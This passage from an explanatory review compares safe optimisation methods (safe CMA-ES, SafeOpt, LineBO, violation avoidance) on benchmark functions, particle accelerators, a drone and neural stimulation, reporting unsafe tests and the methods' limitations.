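Uchida and colleagues used three standard test functions and their own variant of one of them, with 5 and 20 parameters. They ran each method 50 times on each function, always with ten safe seeds. The first experiment covered the early phase of a search, with 1,000 tests per run. An input was unsafe if its score was worse than the median over the whole search region, so half of the region was unsafe.

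With five parameters, safe CMA-ES optimised all four functions and made no unsafe tests in more than 75% of the runs. With 20 parameters, it made some unsafe tests on two of the functions, all in the first few generations. The team attributes these early failures to the GP having too little data for so many parameters. Violation avoidance made about as many unsafe tests as plain CMA-ES.

Safe CMA-ES progressed more slowly than other methods on the simplest function, apparently because it overestimated L. It was faster on another function. Safe inputs were also good inputs in this experiment, so moving candidates into the safe balls improved their scores.

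The second experiment was harder because the optimum lay on the safety limit. An input was unsafe if its first coordinate was above zero. The runs were much longer, with up to 50,000 tests for 5 parameters and 200,000 for 20. Safe CMA-ES had a median of zero unsafe tests on every function, whereas the other versions of CMA-ES continued to run unsafe tests. But safe CMA-ES generally needed more tests to reach the same result, and almost twice as many on one 20-parameter function. Violation avoidance failed to optimise two of the functions.

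These results offer limited reassurance to a team with one drone. The median can be zero violations even if almost half the runs have them, and a success rate of just over 75% could mean a crash in nearly one run in four. Uchida and colleagues suggest a more suitable use, in which engineers have several robots of the same type and can accept breaking a few. Even then, these experiments allowed far more evaluations than the 30 flights in the drone study.

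They also compared safe CMA-ES with several forms of SafeOpt. The original SafeOpt and the modified version without L use a grid, and their computing time grew so quickly between 2 and 5 parameters that the team left them out of the main comparison. The swarm-based version ran with 5 and 20 parameters, but it made no progress on two types of function because its GP did not fit them.

One of these, the ellipsoid function, weights its last coordinate a million times as heavily as its first. The GP in the swarm-based version used a single length-scale for all coordinates. Safe CMA-ES used the same type of kernel but first rescaled the coordinates according to its sampling distribution, which made the function easier to model. The comparison therefore shows the value of good scaling as well as of dropping σ.

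In the same comparison, violation avoidance ran more unsafe tests than safe CMA-ES did. On problems with 20 parameters, halving the weight of safe tests made violation avoidance so strict that it could not find enough acceptable candidates and stopped.

### Margins without σ

None of these methods uses σ, so they all ignore model uncertainty. All except violation avoidance still allow for what might happen between a tested input and the next one. The table compares these allowances with those in SafeOpt and LoSBO.

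| Method | Reach from a safe test | Allowance for noise | Allowance for unknown slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | (lower bound − h) / L | confidence interval from the GP | L, supplied by the engineer |
| LoSBO | (reading − E − h) / L | noise limit E | L, supplied by the engineer |
| LB-SGD | far enough to use up half the margin | repeated tests and a known noise level | measured slope and M |
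| Safe CMA-ES | (reading − h) / L | none | L, estimated from the GP's mean |
| Violation avoidance | halfway to the nearest unsafe test | none | none |

A search can therefore be safe without σ, but it still requires some knowledge of how fast g can change. LB-SGD comes closest to SafeOpt's guarantee because it relies on explicit assumptions about both noise and slope. Safe CMA-ES requires less from the engineer, but its guarantee is weaker.

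Without σ, the search also cannot target regions where it has little data. Suppose the drill's performance has a minor peak at a speed of 0.3 and a better one at 1.0, and every speed between them is safe. SafeOpt would keep expanding its safe set and eventually find the better peak, if its assumptions held. LB-SGD would stop at 0.3 if it started nearby. An engineer could restart it elsewhere, but each restart needs its own safe starting point. Safe CMA-ES samples more widely and may cross a shallow dip, but nothing directs it to untested regions that could contain a better peak.

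Usmanova and colleagues suggest combining their barrier with a global BO model. *Optimal Parameter Adaptation for Safety-Critical Control via Safe Barrier Bayesian Optimization* (2025) does this by putting a logarithmic barrier inside the acquisition function. The barrier replaces the abrupt boundary between certified and uncertified inputs with a smooth penalty, which makes it easier to calculate which input to test next. This restores the global model, but safety again depends on whether the GP's intervals contain the true function.

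## Measured comparisons: unsafe tests and quality of result

*Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2022) reports the first benchmark to test safe evolutionary search and safe Bayesian optimisation side by side. The baseline was an ordinary evolutionary algorithm with no safety check.

### Six methods on two functions

Four of the six methods used safe BO, all with β = 2. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB certified inputs as safe using a Lipschitz constant L, while modified versions of both used only the GP's lower bound. The other two methods were the baseline and the baseline with violation avoidance, which rejects any candidate whose nearest earlier test was unsafe.

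The evolutionary algorithm starts with the safe seeds as its population. It picks two good parents, often swaps some of their coordinates (crossover), and adds random changes with a standard deviation of 0.1. It then keeps the best of the parents and children.

Both test functions had two inputs, each between −5 and 5, and the same score measured both performance and safety. The team ran every method 20 times. Each run started from 2 or 10 safe seeds and had 100 tests.

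The Sphere function has a single peak in the centre. The team set the safety threshold at the 95th percentile of its values, so only a disc with a radius of about 1.3 was safe. The Styblinski–Tang function has four peaks, one in each quarter of the region. The lower left peak scores 78, the upper left and lower right peaks score 64, and the upper right peak scores 50. With the threshold at the 65th percentile, the three highest peaks shared a connected safe area, and the lowest peak was isolated. At the 75th percentile, unsafe areas separated all four peaks.

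### Results when failures did not end the run

On the Sphere function, SafeOpt and Safe-UCB did well on both safety and performance. Their modified versions found better values but made more unsafe tests. Starting with ten seeds instead of two helped every method get closer to the peak. It also gave most of the BO methods a more accurate model, so they made fewer unsafe tests. The evolutionary methods made more unsafe tests, because a population of ten explores more widely than a population of two.

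On the Styblinski–Tang function, the results depended on where the seeds were. The table lists the methods that found a better peak than the peaks near their seeds.

| Location of the seeds | Three highest peaks connected | All four peaks separate |
|---|---|---|
| Around the lowest peak | none | none |
| Around one of the two middle peaks | modified Safe-UCB | none |
| Half around each middle peak (ten seeds) | modified Safe-UCB and both evolutionary methods | both evolutionary methods |

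Overall, the evolutionary methods made more unsafe tests than the safe BO methods, except for modified Safe-UCB, which made a great many. Modified SafeOpt made none on this function when the seeds were split between the two middle peaks, but it quickly settled on one of those peaks.

Modified Safe-UCB probably did so badly because performance and safety were the same function. If its GP overestimated the function's value at an input, that input looked both safe and promising. The algorithm then tested it without using a Lipschitz constant as a second check on safety.

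SafeOpt and Safe-UCB, by contrast, were too cautious and barely improved on their seeds. Kim and colleagues set L to the steepest slope anywhere in the region, which is more than 170 and occurs at the outer edge. Along the straight route from a middle peak to the highest one, the slope never exceeds about 20. With L = 170, even a perfect measurement at a middle peak would let the methods certify only points less than a quarter of a unit away as safe, and the highest peak is 5.7 units away.

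### Why the blind algorithm did fairly well

The evolutionary methods could reach the highest peak by crossover. If one parent is at the upper left peak, (−2.9, 2.7), and the other is at the lower right peak, (2.7, −2.9), swapping their second coordinates puts one child on the highest peak, (−2.9, −2.9), and the other on the lowest, (2.7, 2.7). The search crosses the unsafe gap without testing any point inside it. This also fits the failures in the table, because parents that are all near one peak can't produce a child near another by swapping coordinates.

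Crossover also had a safety advantage on these functions because both compute the score as a sum of one term per coordinate. When two parents swap coordinates, their two children have the same combined score as the parents. If both parents are safe, at least one child must therefore be safe before any random changes are applied. On a machine where the settings interact, such as a drill whose safe speed depends on the pressure, both children could be unsafe.

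Selection also helped, because all the seeds scored above the threshold and every unsafe test scored below it, so an unsafe candidate would almost never become a parent. This protection exists only when performance and safety are the same quantity. If a drill cut fastest just above the speed at which its bit breaks, for example, selection would favour the unsafe settings.

Raising the threshold to the 75th percentile improved the evolutionary methods' results and made unsafe tests less likely, although it made more of the region unsafe. The seeds had to meet the higher threshold too, so they were closer to the peaks.

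Kim and colleagues concluded that the algorithm with no safety check "did not perform that badly", but that evolutionary algorithms are not safe in general. In most of their experiments, violation avoidance made at most slightly fewer unsafe tests than the algorithm with no safety check.

### Results when the first failure ended the run

The ranking changed when the team stopped each run at its first unsafe test. On the Sphere function, only SafeOpt and Safe-UCB still approached the peak efficiently. On the Styblinski–Tang function with all four peaks separate, the modified BO methods did best, and violation avoidance did far worse than before because its first unsafe test usually came early.

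Violation avoidance cannot help under this rule, because it rejects nothing until after the first failure, and by then the run is over.

The evolutionary methods' better peaks are therefore useful to someone with spare drill bits but not to someone with a single drone.

The benchmark is too small to support a general ranking. It used only two functions, each with two parameters, and both suited crossover. Kim and colleagues also gave SafeOpt and Safe-UCB the true maximum slope, which an engineer would not know, and they chose the settings for the evolutionary search after preliminary experiments. The benchmark left out ordinary BO, so it cannot show whether unrestricted exploration is more dangerous than blind search.

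### Ordinary BO against blind search on a proton accelerator

Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022), in *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, made that comparison on a real machine, the High-Intensity Proton Accelerator at the Paul Scherrer Institut in Switzerland. Some protons stray from the beam, and losing too many can damage the equipment. The team tuned magnets to reduce a weighted sum of about 60 readings of these losses while keeping 224 signals below their limits. If a signal gets too high, a protection system shuts down the beam, which takes time to restart.

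The experiments used LineBO, which alternates between tests in a small ball around the current best setting and a search along the most promising line. The ordinary version had no safety check. The safe versions tested only settings whose predicted signals, plus one standard deviation, stayed at least 10% below every limit, and they treated untested settings as unsafe unless nearby data suggested otherwise.

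The first experiment tuned five magnets at low beam intensity, starting from a deliberately poor setting. The table gives the results, with one plotted run for each method.

| Method | First broken limit | Beam shutdown | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LineBO | step 19 | step 19 | run ended early |
| Nelder–Mead | step 2 | step 12 | run ended early |
| CMA-ES | step 12 | none | loss of about 0.1 |
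| Safe LineBO | none reported | none | loss of about 0.1 |

Some broken limits did not cause a shutdown because the team used a signal's warning level as its limit where one was available.

Ordinary BO and Nelder–Mead both stopped the machine, but Nelder–Mead broke a limit much sooner. With the paper's standard settings, LineBO makes its first ten tests close to the start and the next ten along a line. Step 19 would therefore fall in the line stage, the first that allowed large moves. Full BO, which isn't restricted to a line or to the region near the start, could have made a large move from the beginning.

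CMA-ES reached about the same loss as safe LineBO and had one reported violation. But its steps grew as it approached the best settings, because it widened its sampling in directions where combined magnet changes had little effect on the total loss. Such changes can still push one of the 224 signals over its limit.

This is direct evidence that both exploration and blind search can cause shutdowns, but single runs cannot show which does so more often. Stenger and colleagues recommend repeating each method over several random seeds and, where possible, several tasks, and spending as much effort on tuning the baselines as on tuning the new method.

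### A safe method that shut down the beam

The team also tuned 16 magnets at full production intensity, starting from settings that were already good. CMA-ES shut down the beam, and its run ended after 50 steps. A safe version of LineBO that changed one magnet at a time also caused a shutdown, and its run ended after 110 steps. The main safe version, which chose its own search directions, completed two runs without a shutdown.

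These safe versions used an earlier configuration with no 10% margin. With a confidence multiplier of 1, the model gave a setting at the edge of the certified region a 16% chance of breaking the limit. The team had also combined all 224 limits into one constraint by taking the highest signal relative to its limit. This quantity can change slope abruptly when a different signal becomes the highest, so a smooth GP may predict it badly. Kirschner and colleagues suspect that the confidence intervals were wrong for this reason, or that noise pushed a signal over its limit.

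Limiting each step to 10% of the allowed range also saved time, because the accelerator's feedback systems take longer to settle after a large change. A safe version without the limit took about 1.5 times as long to finish. The limit did not noticeably worsen the final results.

### Tuning an X-ray laser

In an earlier study, *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces*, Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2019) tuned the Swiss Free Electron Laser, which produces short X-ray pulses. They first compared ordinary LineBO with Nelder–Mead, running each method twice from the same deliberately poor setting. LineBO improved the pulse energy faster and finished with a higher value.

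They then added a safety constraint to keep the pulse energy above a minimum, so the laser would remain usable during tuning. Safe LineBO stayed above this minimum and also converged faster than ordinary LineBO, because the constraint excluded poor settings from the search. After about 600 steps, or 15 minutes, the pulse energy was higher than with the previous setting, which experts had found with the help of a random local search.

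The comparison with Nelder–Mead covered speed and pulse energy, and the study does not report how many violations Nelder–Mead made. The monitors that detect stray electrons were unavailable for technical reasons, so the safety result concerns poor performance rather than damage.

In the 2022 study, the team ran tests on the laser again, with 16 loss monitors combined into one constraint. CMA-ES and two versions of LineBO reached similar pulse energies. None caused measured losses, so the test could not show which method was safer. The LineBO version with limited steps kept the pulse energy steadier during the search, which matters if other scientists are using the beam at the time.

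LineBO makes safe BO practical with many parameters, and the team used it to tune up to 40 on the laser. But it can miss safe inputs that SafeOpt would reach. In a U-shaped safe region, for example, a straight line from one arm to the other passes through unsafe inputs, while SafeOpt can follow the safe region around the bend.

### Thirty drone flights without a comparison

Berkenkamp and colleagues used modified SafeOpt for all 30 drone flights described earlier, and none scored below the safety minimum. The first few flights used gains close to the starting pair. Later flights tested gains across the safe region, and the last ones refined the best settings. The final controller responded quickly and smoothly.

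The team intended the minimum score to be slightly below the starting controller's, because otherwise the algorithm could not have certified any neighbouring gains as safe. The starting controller was stable, so meeting this minimum required more than avoiding a crash. The team also chose a length-scale of 0.05, which was short relative to the 0.7-wide grid and kept the early steps small.

Thirty flights without a failure are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 10% per flight, if the flights were independent and equally risky.

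The team did not fly the drone with any other search method. From the model and their knowledge of the drone, they predict that ordinary BO would have started with both gains at 0.1, the corner where the GP was most uncertain, and that this controller is unstable. The prediction does not cover how a hill climber with small steps would have performed from the same safe start.

### Stimulating the brain and spinal cord

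Electrical stimulation of the nervous system has a similar problem, because slightly too much current in the wrong place can cause a seizure. The most direct evidence on safe BO for stimulation still comes from the StageOpt trial, which had one patient and compared the algorithm with physicians but not with another search method.

*Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement* (2025) applied BO to six rats performing a rule-switching task. After each response, the algorithm updated a GP of the rat's reaction time and chose the next stimulation amplitude. In all six rats, it settled on a non-zero amplitude that reduced reaction times. These amplitudes were similar to those found in separate sessions that spread tests over the range. These results are evidence that BO found good amplitudes, but they do not show that it did so with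 fewer unsafe tests.

Dastin-van Rijn and Widge (2025), in *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, simulated a search over the amplitude and length of each pulse. They gave the algorithm the true safety limit in advance, so the simulation cannot measure how often Bayesian optimisation would break an unknown limit.

It does show where BO would search when measurements are noisy. Brain responses vary so much that the effect of stimulation is often small compared with the noise. When the largest effect was less than 0.3 times the standard deviation of the noise, standard BO could not reliably find the best settings, even after 1,200 trials. It ran too many tests at the edges of the permitted region, where the GP remained most uncertain. For the smallest effects, UCB did no better than random search. Its confidence multiplier rose to about 7.4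 by the end, which strongly favoured uncertain settings.

The safety limit was part of that edge. If the algorithm had to learn the limit from noisy results, tests there would be among the most likely to cross it. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge corrected the bias by rescaling the inputs and using a kernel that discouraged tests at the edges. BO then worked reliably even when the effect was a tenth of the noise.

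Clinicians still adjust spinal stimulation settings mostly by trial and error, according to *Spinal Cord‐Computer Interface for Motor Recovery After Spinal Cord Injury* (2026). The review proposes building a computer model of each patient's spinal cord so that an algorithm can narrow down the settings under safety constraints before anyone tries them on the patient.

### Where engineers use safe methods

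Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies. A comparison of the review's lists shows that the 16 safe-exploration studies among them are spread unevenly across applications.

| Application | Hardware studies | Studies with safe exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstrators | 26 | 6 |
| Industrial and process control | 11 | 5 |
| Medical | 17 | 0 |

The other five safe studies involved walking robots, a robotic gripper, a race car and a robot that plays hockey. One medical study, on a robotic knee prosthesis, used constrained BO.

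The medical studies may have been safe despite the zero. Many of them tuned exoskeletons and other assistive devices, for which engineers may already know a harmless range of settings. The review also concentrates on robotics and control engineering, so it leaves out some medical work, including the StageOpt trial.
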